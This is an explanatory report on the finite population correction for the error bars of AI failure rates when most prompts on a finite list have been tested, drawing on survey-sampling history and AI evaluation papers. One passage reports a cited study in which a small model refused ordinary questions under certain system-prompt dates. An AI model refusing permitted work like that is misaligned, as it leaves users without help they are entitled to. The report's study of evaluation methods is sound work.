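# Finite population correction for AI failure rates when most of the possible prompts have been tested

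## Error bars, independent draws and finite lists

The finite population correction is an adjustment from survey sampling that shrinks an estimate's margin of error when the sample includes a large share of the population. Opinion pollsters rarely need it because they poll only a thousand or so people out of millions. In some tests of AI systems, however, evaluators write a template, list every prompt it can produce, and run most of them. The usual error bars for AI test results don't account for the size of the list, so they can be several times too wide when few prompts remain untested.

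### Failure rates and error bars

A failure rate is the share of tests in which a model does something the evaluators count as wrong, such as getting a sum wrong or helping with a request it should have refused. Many failure rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed method of scoring. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls such a set an "evaluation" and acknowledges that others say "benchmark". It calls a single question a "test item" and a single attempt at the question a "trial".

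Other failure rates come from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. In looser everyday use, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many people mean a group of testers who repeatedly prompt a model, changing strategy as they go, to get unwanted output. Red teams often report what is, for the model's developer, a failure rate: the attack success rate, or the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour.

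Each of these rates would have been slightly different with a different selection of prompts. The standard error is the standard deviation of the rate over imagined repeats of the whole test, each with a fresh selection. A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the true rate. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, proposed the name for intervals that come from a rule with a known error frequency. Someone who always asserts that the true value lies inside such an interval will be wrong no more often than a limit chosen in advance, now usually 5% of the time.

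Coverage is the share of repeated samples whose interval contains the true value. A "95%" interval may not have 95% coverage if the assumptions behind it fail. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), standard 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, which leaves an evaluator overconfident. When nearly all the prompts on a finite list have been tested, standard intervals are instead much wider than necessary, so they contain the true value almost every time.

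### The usual formula

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or something similar alongside their results. The usual method for calculating these assumes, as Miller (2024) states explicitly in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. The draws are then "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that every draw has the same chance p of producing a failure, and independent means that this chance stays at p whatever the earlier draws produced.

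The formula follows in a few steps. Score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, so that the failure rate is simply the mean of the scores. A single score lies 1 − p away from its expected value with probability p, and p away from it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n gives the mean and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

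standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so evaluators use the observed failure rate instead. The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it. The multiplier is 1.96 because the mean of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve, by the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title above), and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

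The formula includes the number of prompts that the evaluators tested but not the number they could have tested, so testing 900 prompts out of a thousand gives the same error bar as testing 900 out of a billion.

### A list of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot helps with requests it should refuse. The team chooses 20 types of request, words each type in 10 ways, and writes each phrasing in 5 languages, which makes 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 prompts. The team wants to make a claim about only these prompts, so they form the complete prompt list, with size N = 1,000. The team then picks 900 of them at random and runs them. This sample has size n = 900, and the sampling fraction f, the share of the list tested, is n/N = 0.9.

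The chatbot fails on k = 90 of the 900. The team wants to know M, the number of failing prompts on the whole list, or equivalently the failure rate M/N. We assume for now that each prompt either always passes or always fails. Real models often answer the same prompt differently between runs, which adds a separate source of error.

The observed failure rate is 90/900, or 10%. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/900) = 0.01, or one percentage point, and a 95% interval from 8.0% to 12.0%.

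Part of that interval is impossible. The team has already found 90 failing prompts, so even if all 100 untested prompts pass, the failure rate over the list is 90/1,000, or 9.0%. The lower end of the interval, 8.0%, is below that minimum. In whole prompts, the interval runs from 81 to 119, and the first nine of those 39 values are lower than the number of failures already found.

Counting also sets an upper limit. If all 100 untested prompts fail, M is 190 and the rate is 19.0%, so every value in the upper half of the usual interval is possible, though the highest are very unlikely. For the true rate to lie above the interval, at least 30 of the 100 untested prompts would have to fail, three times the rate among the tested ones. The team left those 100 out at random. If the full list had 120 failing prompts, a random hundred would contain 12 of them on average, and 30 would be extremely unlikely.

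The usual formula is arithmetically correct, but it assumes an infinite population. Testing 900 prompts from such a population leaves infinitely many untested, so a true failure rate of 8.0% is quite compatible with a sample rate of 10%. An evaluator who cares about that wider population may still want the wide interval. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* treats performance on the wider population and performance on the fixed benchmark as separate quantities, and finds the usual interval too wide when the target is the fixed benchmark.

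### Drawing with and without replacement

The 900 prompts in the example are all different. The team drew them without replacement, meaning that once a prompt is picked, it is off the list for later picks, so the draws are not independent. Drawing with replacement means returning each prompt to the list before the next pick, so the same prompt can turn up more than once. Montaquila and Kalton point out in *Sampling from Finite Populations* that standard statistical theory generally assumes drawing with replacement, in which the draws are independent.

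A list of four prompts can illustrate the difference between drawing with and without replacement. Suppose prompts A and B fail while C and D pass, so the true failure rate is 50%. If an evaluator draws two prompts at random, there are sixteen equally likely ordered results with replacement and twelve without.

| Failure rate in the sample | With replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | AA, AB, BA, BB | AB, BA |
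| 50% | AC, AD, BC, BD, CA, CB, DA, DB | AC, AD, BC, BD, CA, CB, DA, DB |
| 0% | CC, CD, DC, DD | CD, DC |

The right-hand column leaves out the doubles AA, BB, CC and DD. Each of them gives a failure rate of 0% or 100%, as far from the truth as a sample can get. In a double, the second draw repeats a prompt whose result the evaluator already has, so it also repeats the first draw's error. Without the doubles, the chance of an extreme result falls from one in two to one in three. Both methods are right on average, since the mean of either column is 50%, but the standard deviation of the sample rate drops from about 35 percentage points to about 29. The usual formula gives 35, the figure for drawing with replacement.

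The gap between drawing with and without replacement grows as the sample covers more of the list. Ignoring order, there are four ways to draw three prompts without replacement: ABC and ABD, with a failure rate of 67%, and ACD and BCD, with 33%. Each is off by about 17 points. Three draws with replacement still give 0% or 100% a quarter of the time. Drawing four prompts without replacement always gives ABCD and a failure rate of exactly 50%, while four draws with replacement are off by 50 points one time in eight.

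Another way to see why the spread shrinks is to follow the odds from draw to draw. The first prompt fails with probability 2/4. If it does fail, one failing prompt remains among three, and the chance of a second failure drops to 1/3. If the first prompt passes, the chance of a failure next rises to 2/3. Each draw tilts the odds towards the opposite result, so a run of bad luck tends to correct itself. (Gamblers believe this of roulette wheels, wrongly, because a wheel draws with replacement. It is true of a pack of cards.)

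On longer lists, each draw changes the odds for the next only slightly, but the changes accumulate. Runestone Academy's *Sampling Words (cont.)*, a page of an online statistics textbook, uses a population of 268 words, 110 of them short. The first word drawn is short with probability 110/268, about 0.410. The second is short with probability 109/267, about 0.408, if the first was short, and 110/267, about 0.412, if it was not. For samples of ten words, the effect is small. The usual formula gives a standard deviation of 0.156 for the share of short words, and a simulation of 10,000 samples gave 0.153. For samples of 100 words, the formula gives 0.049 and the simulation gave about 0.039. When the textbook draws samples of 100 from a population a hundred times larger, with the same share of short words, the simulated figure returns to almost exactly 0.049, because each sample is now a much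 smaller share of the population.

In the chatbot example, the combined effect of earlier draws on the next one becomes large. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts fail, so the first draw has a 10% chance of failure. If the first 800 draws include 90 of the failing prompts, ten more than expected, only ten remain among the last 200, and the next draw has a 5% chance of failure.

This randomness comes only from which prompts the team runs, because whether a given prompt fails is a fixed fact about the model. Montaquila and Kalton describe this as the design-based approach, the usual one in survey research, where the aim is to describe a population, such as a country's adults or a town's houses, as it stands.

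### Origins in survey sampling

The British statistician A. L. Bowley was among the first to put the approach into practice. His 1912 study of Reading used a sample from a list of houses, according to the history *Sample survey theory and methods*. Bowley also asked how the error of a mean changes when the sample is more than a negligible part of the population, and Isserlis (1918) answered in *On the Value of a Mean as Calculated from a Sample*. The usual standard error, the population's standard deviation divided by √n, is an approximation that assumes a very large population and a sample that is a very small part of it. Isserlis gave the exact value and credited it to an earlier paper by Karl Pearson.

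One of Isserlis's illustrations happens to use the same numbers as the chatbot example. If a population of 1,000 is repeatedly split at random into groups of 100 and 900, the mean of the larger group is nine times as accurate as the mean of the smaller. For samples of 900 and 100 from an infinite population, the factor would be only three. It is nine here because choosing 900 prompts to test also determines the 100 left out, so the two groups' errors, weighted by size, must cancel. If the 100 untested prompts fail at a rate nine percentage points above that of the whole list, the 900 tested prompts must fail at a rate exactly one point below it.

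Jerzy Neyman published results on means of samples drawn without replacement in Polish in 1923 and again in English in 1925. Two years later, according to Fienberg and Tanur (1995), Isserlis and Major Greenwood publicly accused him of failing to acknowledge earlier work by the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff.

Neyman's 1934 paper had more influence on practice. Two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, had needed to keep a sample of the 1921 census returns, and chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample would resemble the country in its main characteristics. Neyman objected that probabilities and standard errors don't apply to a sample that wasn't chosen at random. The same objection applies when a team picks its 900 prompts by hand.

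The theory for finite populations was in place by the time Cochran published *Sampling Techniques* (1953), long a standard textbook. But Cochran wrote that the difference from the infinite case seldom matters in practice, because most surveys reach only a small part of their population. That is a fair description of surveys, and it probably helps explain why the formula without N became the default elsewhere. A few AI evaluators have since returned to finite-population theory. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) applies the correction to its standard errors, and *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) treats a benchmark's question bank as a finite population from the start.

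## Deciding which failure rate the interval describes

The team in the running example can use its 900 results to estimate either of two failure rates. The listed-prompt failure rate is the share of failures over all 1,000 prompts on the list. The wider-population failure rate is the share of failures the team would expect over a much larger, unlisted population of similar prompts, such as everything users might type to get the same kinds of help. The finite population correction gives the right interval for the listed-prompt rate but a far too narrow one for the wider-population rate.

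### One result, two intervals

The best estimate of both rates is the observed 10%. Only the intervals differ.

For the listed-prompt rate, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − f, which is 0.1 when the team has tested nine-tenths of the list. This multiplies the standard error by √0.1, reducing it from 1 percentage point to about 0.32. The 95% interval is then about ±0.6 points, from 9.4% to 10.6%. That is 94 to 106 failures on the full list, so the interval no longer includes totals below the 90 failures already found.

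For the wider-population rate, the team should leave the correction out and keep the usual interval of about ±2.0 points. To see why, imagine that chance enters twice. First someone draws the 1,000 listed prompts at random from the wider population, and then the team draws 900 of the 1,000. The variances of the two steps add up:

p(1 − p)/N + (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)/n

The size of the list, N, cancels, which leaves the usual formula. In the example, drawing the list contributes 0.00009 to the variance and drawing the 900 contributes 0.00001. The correction keeps only the 0.00001, so applying it to the wider population omits nine-tenths of the variance. *The Effects of Finite Sampling Corrections on State Assessment Sample Requirements* (Chromy, 1998) describes the same sum for school tests in small US states, where the sample can include nearly every school. One of the paper's two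 models applies the correction and then adds back the variance of the finite population, treated as a random draw from an infinite one.

The difference between the two intervals grows gradually as the team tests more of the list. The table assumes that 10% of the tested prompts fail each time.

| Prompts tested, out of 1,000 | Listed-prompt rate | Wider-population rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.6 points | ±5.9 points |
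| 500 | ±1.9 points | ±2.6 points |
| 900 | ±0.6 points | ±2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0 | ±1.9 points |

The choice of target hardly matters after 100 prompts, but it matters a great deal after all 1,000, when the test becomes a census. The team then knows the listed-prompt rate exactly, as long as each prompt always passes or always fails, but knows the wider-population rate only to within about ±1.9 points. Finishing the list is therefore a poor use of money for a team that cares about the wider population. Narrowing the wider-population interval to ±0.6 points would take about 9,000 prompts, each drawn independently from that population.

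### Whether a census has sampling error

An error bar of ±1.9 points can make sense even for a test that left nothing out. Statisticians debated the same issue for national censuses. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, accepted that a census has to be complete when its purpose is to count the people present on a given date. But they held that a census "is only a sample" when it is used for scientific generalisations and decisions about what to do next, because the data come from the past and the inferences concern the future.

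W. Edwards Deming, then at the US Bureau of the Census, gave the reasoning at more length in *Some thoughts on statistical inference* (1941). Births, deaths and migrations, he argues, result from many chance causes as well as a society's underlying social and economic ones, so even a perfect census describes only one of the populations that those causes might have produced. He also argues that testing every article a factory made last month gives only a sample of what the same machines could have made. The same argument applies to the list of 1,000 prompts. Another team with the same instructions would have worded the requests differently, and the chatbot might have failed on 8% or 12% of that team's list.

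Deming made an exception for a plain inventory, such as one taken for taxation, and later built a general distinction on it. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), he calls a study enumerative if its results will guide action on the things studied, and analytic if they will guide action on the process that produced those things. A buyer who tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is doing an enumerative study. So is a government that counts people to allot seats in Congress, since the number of seats depends on how many people live in an area and not on why they live there. A comparison of two drugs is analytic, because its purpose is to choose a treatment for future patients. Deming distinguishes the two by whether a 100% sample would answer the question. It would fully answer an enumerative question, apart from flaws in the method of measurement, but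 would leave an analytic one open.

The argument against reporting sampling error for a census is that no sampling took place. Nobody drew the United States population at random from a set of possible populations, or the 1,000 prompts from a set of possible prompts, so a standard error would describe a draw that never happened. Neyman's objection to the 29 hand-picked Italian districts applies here too. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) discuss researchers who want to generalise from their data to a larger setting. In the summary of a 2012 reprint, they call inference from convenience samples "a risky business" and doubt that statistical technique gets far without a deep understanding of how the data arose. If a census finds exactly 100 failures among 1,000 prompts, an error bar on that count would also suggest to readers that the count might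 be wrong.

Deming would have agreed about the count, so much of the dispute disappears once both sides say which question they are answering. The rest concerns the ±1.9 points, which still means something when the list was not a random draw, but less than it appears to. It shows how much the failure rate would vary across repeated lists of 1,000 drawn from a population that the existing list represents fairly. If the team happened to write unusually blunt requests, which the chatbot refuses more readily than subtle ones, the whole interval is in the wrong place, and the formula does not account for that.

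Deming was even more pessimistic about analytic studies. He thought it was impossible to calculate the risk of a wrong decision in one, because nobody has data on future conditions. An airline wrote to him that nine aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and Deming asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. From then on, he required the engineer or other expert to state the range of conditions for a test in advance, and explained that the results would hold only within that range.

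Part of the target can be fixed while the rest is open. The US school tests that Chromy studied were meant to include 2,500 students from at least 100 schools in each state, but Delaware had only 48 schools with a twelfth grade in the 1993 figures. Chromy preferred to apply the correction to differences between schools but not to differences between students. On this view, the schools and the communities they serve are particular, existing places, while the students' results come from a continuing process within each school. Similarly, if a company's policy bans exactly 20 types of request and an AI team tests 10 phrasings of each, the team could treat the types as fixed and the phrasings as examples of the many that users might think of.

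### Skill, fixed question banks and NIST's two accuracies

AI evaluators have taken both sides of the census argument, mostly without mentioning censuses. Miller takes the analytic side, treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from an infinite super-population so that an analyst can look beyond the particular questions and study the skill behind the answers. His opening example is a choice between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for work that involves coding and mathematical reasoning. One benchmark in the example has 5,000 mathematics problems. Whoever picks the model presumably has other problems to solve, and the score is useful only as a guide to those. In Miller's framework, testing all 5,000 doesn't remove the error, because the variation between questions belongs to the super-population. Only testing more questions can reduce it.

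Skyler Wu, Yash Nair and Emmanuel Candès take the enumerative approach in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. They treat each answer in the question bank as a fixed but unknown 0 or 1, estimate only the average over the bank, and don't assume the questions are i.i.d. They do this because benchmark builders often include adversarial questions and edge cases on purpose, so the bank need not represent what users ask. They add that the constant arrival of new models and shifts in the data can break an i.i.d. assumption, while the average over a fixed bank remains well defined.

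With the finite target, the guarantee covers only the prompts in the bank. That is acceptable for the work Wu, Nair and Candès have in mind, in which an organisation tests many versions of a model on the same large suite and wants to estimate each version's score on the whole suite without running every prompt, but it would be of little use to Miller's buyer.

NIST uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the broader universe of similar questions. These correspond to the listed-prompt rate and the wider-population rate, but count successes instead of failures. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 announcement of its paper on statistical models, compares the two on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The researchers took the simple average of each model's scores, with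 the usual standard error, and compared the resulting intervals with those from other methods.

For benchmark accuracy, the simple-average intervals were much wider than those from a valid method that treats the questions as fixed. For generalized accuracy, the simple-average intervals were valid, though NIST could narrow them by running each question more times or by fitting a statistical model that needs extra assumptions. The estimates themselves were similar whichever method the researchers used. An evaluator who looks only at the score therefore gets no hint that there are two targets. (The intervals for benchmark accuracy didn't shrink to nothing, even with every question in use, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.)

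The choice of target can also change the conclusion of a comparison. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the running example, suppose half the list concerns fraud and half concerns weapons, and a census finds 45 failures among the 500 fraud prompts and 55 among the 500 weapons prompts. On this list, the chatbot's failure rate is exactly two percentage points higher for weapons. But if the prompts are independent draws from wider populations of fraud and weapons prompts, the interval for the difference is about ±3.7 points, which includes zero, so the results don't establish that the chatbot is worse on weapons in general.

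Chromy reports that Cochran's textbook makes this argument about comparisons between groups in general. A test of whether two group averages could have come from the same infinite population is about that infinite population, so it should omit the finite population correction, however large the sampling fraction.

### When the usual interval is too narrow

*Variance Estimation for Superpopulation Parameters* (Korn and Graubard, 1998) confirms that leaving out the correction is enough to describe the wider population for simple random samples under a simple model of that population, but not for stratified samples. *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys* (Graubard and Korn, 2002) adds that for samples of whole clusters, the standard formulas can greatly understate the variation in the wider population, even if the sample covers only a small fraction of the individual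 units.

A list made from a template has this problem because its 1,000 prompts come from only 20 types of request. If the team wants to generalise to types it didn't include, it has a sample of 20. Suppose the chatbot fails on 20% of the prompts for ten of the types and on none for the other ten. The overall rate is still 10%, but the standard deviation between types is about 10 points. The standard error of an average over 20 types is then about 10/√20, or 2.2 points, and the interval is about ±4.4. That is more than twice the ±1.9 in the table above, after a complete census of the same list.

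Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, measured this effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 test questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. They ran six small open models, three from Google's Gemma family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on every question. They took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They averaged the question scores within each subject and then averaged the 57 subject scores, so every subject counted equally.

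The usual formula, which treats all 14,042 answers as independent, gave 95% half-widths (the number after the "±") of 0.72 to 0.83 points. Lin and colleagues then treated the subjects in each of four broad domains, such as STEM and the humanities, as a sample from an unlimited number of possible subjects. The half-widths rose to between 3.29 and 5.26 points because scores varied greatly by subject. The larger Gemma 2 model, for example, got 39% right in its worst subject and 95% in its best. The differences were also stable. When the researchers repeatedly split each subject's questions into random halves, the subject scores from the two halves had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.95, depending on the model and domain.

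These two sets of figures are not quite comparable. The narrow ones are 1.96 standard errors, while the wide ones are cautious upper bounds that use a larger multiplier (about 2.72) and deliberately high estimates of the variance. A rougher comparison takes the spread of subject scores that Lin and colleagues report for each model, divides it by √57 and multiplies by 1.96. If the subjects are independent draws, this gives half-widths of about 2.5 to 4.4 points. So the method explains part of the gap, but the intervals are still at least three times as wide as the narrow ones.

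Lin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove from a single benchmark that its subjects behave like draws from an endless supply. Their correlations only check for signs that should be present if the subjects do. They also note that the wide intervals leave out the uncertainty in estimating how much subjects vary, and that MMLU contains some faulty questions and answers. Beyond these caveats, it is unclear what would count as a "possible subject", since the people who compiled MMLU did not pick its 57 subjects at random from a list of all possible ones.

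For models that had answered a whole benchmark, NIST found the usual interval too wide for describing performance on that fixed set of questions, while Lin and colleagues found it too narrow for conclusions that extend to subjects MMLU doesn't contain. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues estimate the full MMLU score from random subsets of its questions. This estimate concerns the fixed set, and variation between subjects adds no extra term to their bound.

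### Prompts that are not on the list

For a claim about a deployed system, the choice of failure rate usually depends only on whether the system can receive a prompt that is not on the list.

A hospital tool might have three menus, from which a nurse picks one of 20 medicines, one of 10 standard questions and one of 5 languages. The software fills in a template with these choices and sends it to the model. The tool can send only 1,000 different prompts, all of which are on the list. The hospital needs the listed-prompt rate, and the corrected interval of ±0.6 points is right. If the team tests the remaining 100 prompts, no sampling error is left. However, the rate counts every prompt equally, and nurses will surely use some far more than others, so it is not the share of real queries that go wrong.

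The team should check what reaches the model before relying on this. Software often adds text to a prompt that users never see, such as the date, the earlier part of the conversation or a passage from a patient's notes. The menus then still offer 1,000 combinations, but the model can receive far more than 1,000 prompts, so the list contains only examples of them.

The chatbot in the running example takes free text, so the prompts on its list are only examples of what users can ask. Users can also make banned requests in wordings, languages and types that aren't on the list. The team can accurately say that the chatbot fails on 10% of these 1,000 prompts, give or take 0.6 points, but it can't justify that margin for harmful requests in general. It could defend ±2.0 points if the listed prompts were independent draws from the requests that users make, and it would need a wider interval to cover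 new types of request. No interval of this kind covers users who keep rewording a request until the chatbot complies.

Some claims about a free-text system concern only the prompts on the list. A developer who has patched the chatbot may want to know how many of the 1,000 prompts still fail, and the corrected interval suits that purpose. The hospital, by contrast, may want to know whether its tool will be as reliable next year, after the supplier has updated the model. That is an analytic question in Deming's sense, and a census of this year's answers doesn't settle it.

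Deming described a similar case at a railway that carried iron ore. Two years of tests showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of ore per car. The railway's engineers and accountants could use the result because their knowledge of the work made them confident that later years would be about the same. Deming wrote that statistical theory could not predict this. The hospital would likewise have to rely on what the supplier knows about the update, or run the 1,000 prompts again.

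Tools that combine menus with a free-text box need two failure rates. The team can report a corrected interval for the menu prompts, but for the box it has to collect a sample of the messages people actually type.

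## Listing the prompts and drawing the sample

A corrected interval can be badly wrong if the list is missing prompts, or if the team left some prompts untested for any reason other than chance, even when the arithmetic is right.

### Building the list

The team starts from a template with blanks, or slots, and lists every value allowed in each slot. If every value can go with every other, the total number of prompts, N, is the number of values in each slot, multiplied together. For example, 20 request types, 10 phrasings and 5 languages make 1,000 prompts.

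Often some values can't sensibly be combined with others, and N is then a sum of smaller products. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) examined whether models judge a sentence differently when only the name in it changes. The researchers put 984 politicians into 4,150 templates about politicians, 228 countries into 4,050 templates about countries, and 1,200 companies into 4,100 templates about companies, which makes 9,927,000 sentences. Combining every name with every template would have made nearly 30 million, including mismatched sentences such as one accusing a country of selling faulty products. Each sentence came in three languages and four prompt formats, so N is about 119 million for a claim about one model. The paper's "1.9 billion data points" counts each prompt once for each of the 16 models.

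Next, the team removes combinations that the system can never receive. For example, the hospital tool might offer a question about splitting tablets only for medicines that come as tablets. Prompts that are unlikely but possible stay on the list.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, made this kind of cut when they searched models' vocabularies for faulty tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and its vocabulary is the full list of them. Some tokens are unreachable, often because of a configuration error, so no text ever turns into them. Land and Bartolo left these out, along with tokens that contain only part of a character. For the open model OLMo, this reduced the list from 50,280 entries to 49,575. The unreachable tokens clearly don't belong on a list of possible inputs. Excluding the partial characters is harder to justify, because Land and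 Bartolo did so for the difficulty of building test prompts from them, which is a limit of the test rather than the model. A claim about everything the model can read should count them as untested.

The team should also remove exact duplicates from the list. Two English phrasings may translate into the same sentence in another language, and that sentence would then count twice in the failure rate and have two chances of entering the sample. To find duplicates, the team should compare the finished prompts, since different slot values can produce identical text. Prompts that differ only by a comma should both stay on the list, because a model may well answer them differently.

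Counting the prompts cannot show that the team permitted the right values. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and several different cues for the same social group. The size and even the direction of the measured bias changed with the choice of cue. A census of a huge list built on one kind of cue would have missed this.

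### What counts as one prompt

N should count whatever receives a single pass or fail. Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025), in *ESBBQ and CABBQ*, built Spanish and Catalan versions of BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, with 27,320 questions in each version. To score one question, they send the model 11 inputs, each containing a different possible answer, and take the answer the model gives the highest probability. The model processes 300,520 inputs per language, but N is 27,320 because each set of 11 inputs produces one score.

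Scoring the answers one at a time also makes their order irrelevant. If the model were given all three options at once, they could appear in six orders, and a model may favour whichever option comes first. The team would then have to either fix one order, which limits the claim to that order, or list all six, which raises N to 163,920. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues recommend listing every order if the answers can't be scored separately.

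Prompts in different languages can also go on one list or on separate lists. Elbouanani and colleagues count the same sentence in English, Russian and Chinese as three prompts on one list, while the Spanish and Catalan benchmarks are separate lists, each with its own failure rate. Either choice is fine if the claim about the failure rate covers the same languages as the list.

The prompt includes the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before the user's message, and any date in it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, that began refusing ordinary questions under certain dates, sometimes on the grounds that its knowledge ended before then. With plausible dates, the large losses in performance nearly disappeared, but results on individual questions still changed. A team that wants a fixed list should therefore fix the date and report it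 with the result, because a date that updates daily creates a new list of 1,000 prompts each day of testing.

### When N is wrong

Suppose the chatbot has a "short answers" setting that adds a line to the system prompt, and the team forgot about it. Each prompt can run with the setting on or off, so there are 2,000 possible prompts, and the 900 tested cover 45% of them instead of 90%. The factor 1 − f should then be 0.55 instead of 0.1, which widens the interval from ±0.6 to about ±1.5 points.

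Even the wider interval is wrong, because the team did not draw its 900 prompts from all 2,000. Prompts with the setting on had no chance of selection. If short answers leave the chatbot less room to explain a refusal, it might fail far more often with the setting on, and the sample contains no information about that. The team can either test the other 1,000 prompts or limit its claim to the setting it used.

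Counting too many prompts is safer than counting too few, because it makes the interval too wide. If 50 of the 1,000 can never occur and the team's 900 are all among the other 950, coverage is 95%, and the interval should be ±0.45 points instead of ±0.6. Those 50 prompts are only 5% of the list, but they are half of the 100 the team thought it had left to test. The correction depends on the number of untested prompts, so either kind of mistake matters more as coverage rises.

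A team can easily check its list by multiplying the number of options in each slot and comparing the result with the number of lines in the file. Elbouanani and colleagues give a total of 1,906,780,800 tests in the text, but their table adds up to 1,905,984,000. The difference of 796,800, or 0.04% of the total, is exactly the number of tests for one politician. This can't have affected their findings, but a team that claims a census should find out whether that politician was on the list.

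### Complete lists in published evaluations

A model's vocabulary makes a good list because the developer has already written it down. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a census of ten models' vocabularies. They asked each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a "glitch token" if the model failed any of the three tasks. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 of 128,256 tokens (17.2%) and Qwen3.8-27B on 29,451 of 248,320 (11.9%). The models ran with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token, so a rerun should give the same counts.

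These rates have no sampling error, but they depend on the tasks used. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens, depending on the model, failed only the counting task. An earlier census in *GlitchProber* (2024) used only repetition and found 6,425 glitch tokens among the 32,000 in Llama 2. Land and Bartolo also ran their repetition test on all 49,575 remaining OLMo tokens and confirmed 191 as faulty. Their definition was much stricter, counting a token as faulty only if the model gave the right token a probability below 1%.

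The two template-based bias audits above are also censuses, but only of the grids their authors built. Elbouanani and colleagues had a language model write the templates and name the companies, and chose politicians to balance political leanings and countries. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues ran every combination of their slot values, but limited the number of combinations by, for example, allowing only two first names per gender and ethnic group. The original BBQ filled some slots at random and randomly cut down long lists of names, so it is a partly random sample of a larger grid.

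Arithmetic is this report's oldest example of a prompt list that evaluators could have tested in full. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested "2 digit addition" with both numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 99. That allows 100 × 100 = 10,000 problems, counting 48 + 76 and 76 + 48 separately. OpenAI's researchers used 2,000 random problems and don't mention removing repeats. If they drew each problem independently, they would have tested about 1,813 different problems, or 18% of the list. Such a sample is drawn with replacement, so the usual formula applies to all 2,000 results without a correction. To use the correction, an evaluator could drop the repeats and treat the rest as a simple random sample without replacement. For five-digit addition, which has 10 billion possible problems, the two methods give almost the same result.

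*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) describes a sampling method closer to what the correction requires. For numbers of up to four digits, the researchers listed all possible combinations and sampled 1,000 at random for each length. Their two-digit list is probably shorter than OpenAI's, because if "two-digit" means 10 to 99, there are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 problems. Evaluators can therefore have different values of N for tasks with the same name.

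The word-unscrambling tasks in the GPT-3 paper also use a convenient subset, the 10,000 most frequent English words of 5 to 14 letters. Common words are probably easier to unscramble than rare ones, so the scores describe those 10,000 words and not English words in general.

### Drawing the sample

The correction assumes a simple random sample without replacement, in which every set of n distinct prompts is equally likely. To draw one, the team can save the finished prompts in a file that nobody edits afterwards, shuffle the list with a random number generator, and run the first n prompts in the shuffled order. When it shuffles the list, it records the seed (the number that starts the generator) and the software version.

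A fair shuffle makes all N! orders of the list equally likely. Any set of n prompts fills the first n places in n!(N − n)! of those orders, so its chance of selection is n!(N − n)!/N!, which is the same for every set. The recorded seed lets an outsider repeat the shuffle and confirm that the team ran the selected prompts. The team should choose the seed only once, because reshuffling until the sample "looks representative" is a form of the hand-picking that Neyman objected to.

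Testing the first 90% of a file in its original order does not give a random sample, because files have a structure. If the team's file lists the request types one by one, with 50 lines each, the first 900 lines contain all of the first 18 types and nothing from the last two. Suppose the team added its two most difficult types at the end, and the chatbot fails on half of those 100 prompts. With 90 failures in the first 900 lines, the true rate is (90 + 50)/1,000, or 14%, but the corrected interval from those lines runs from 9.4% to 10.6%.

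A version of this appears in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), which uses the first seven templates of its main grid for one of its tests. That is a convenient subset. It may be good enough for studying how a bias arises, but it can't support an interval for the whole grid. (Even a random choice of whole templates would need a different formula.)

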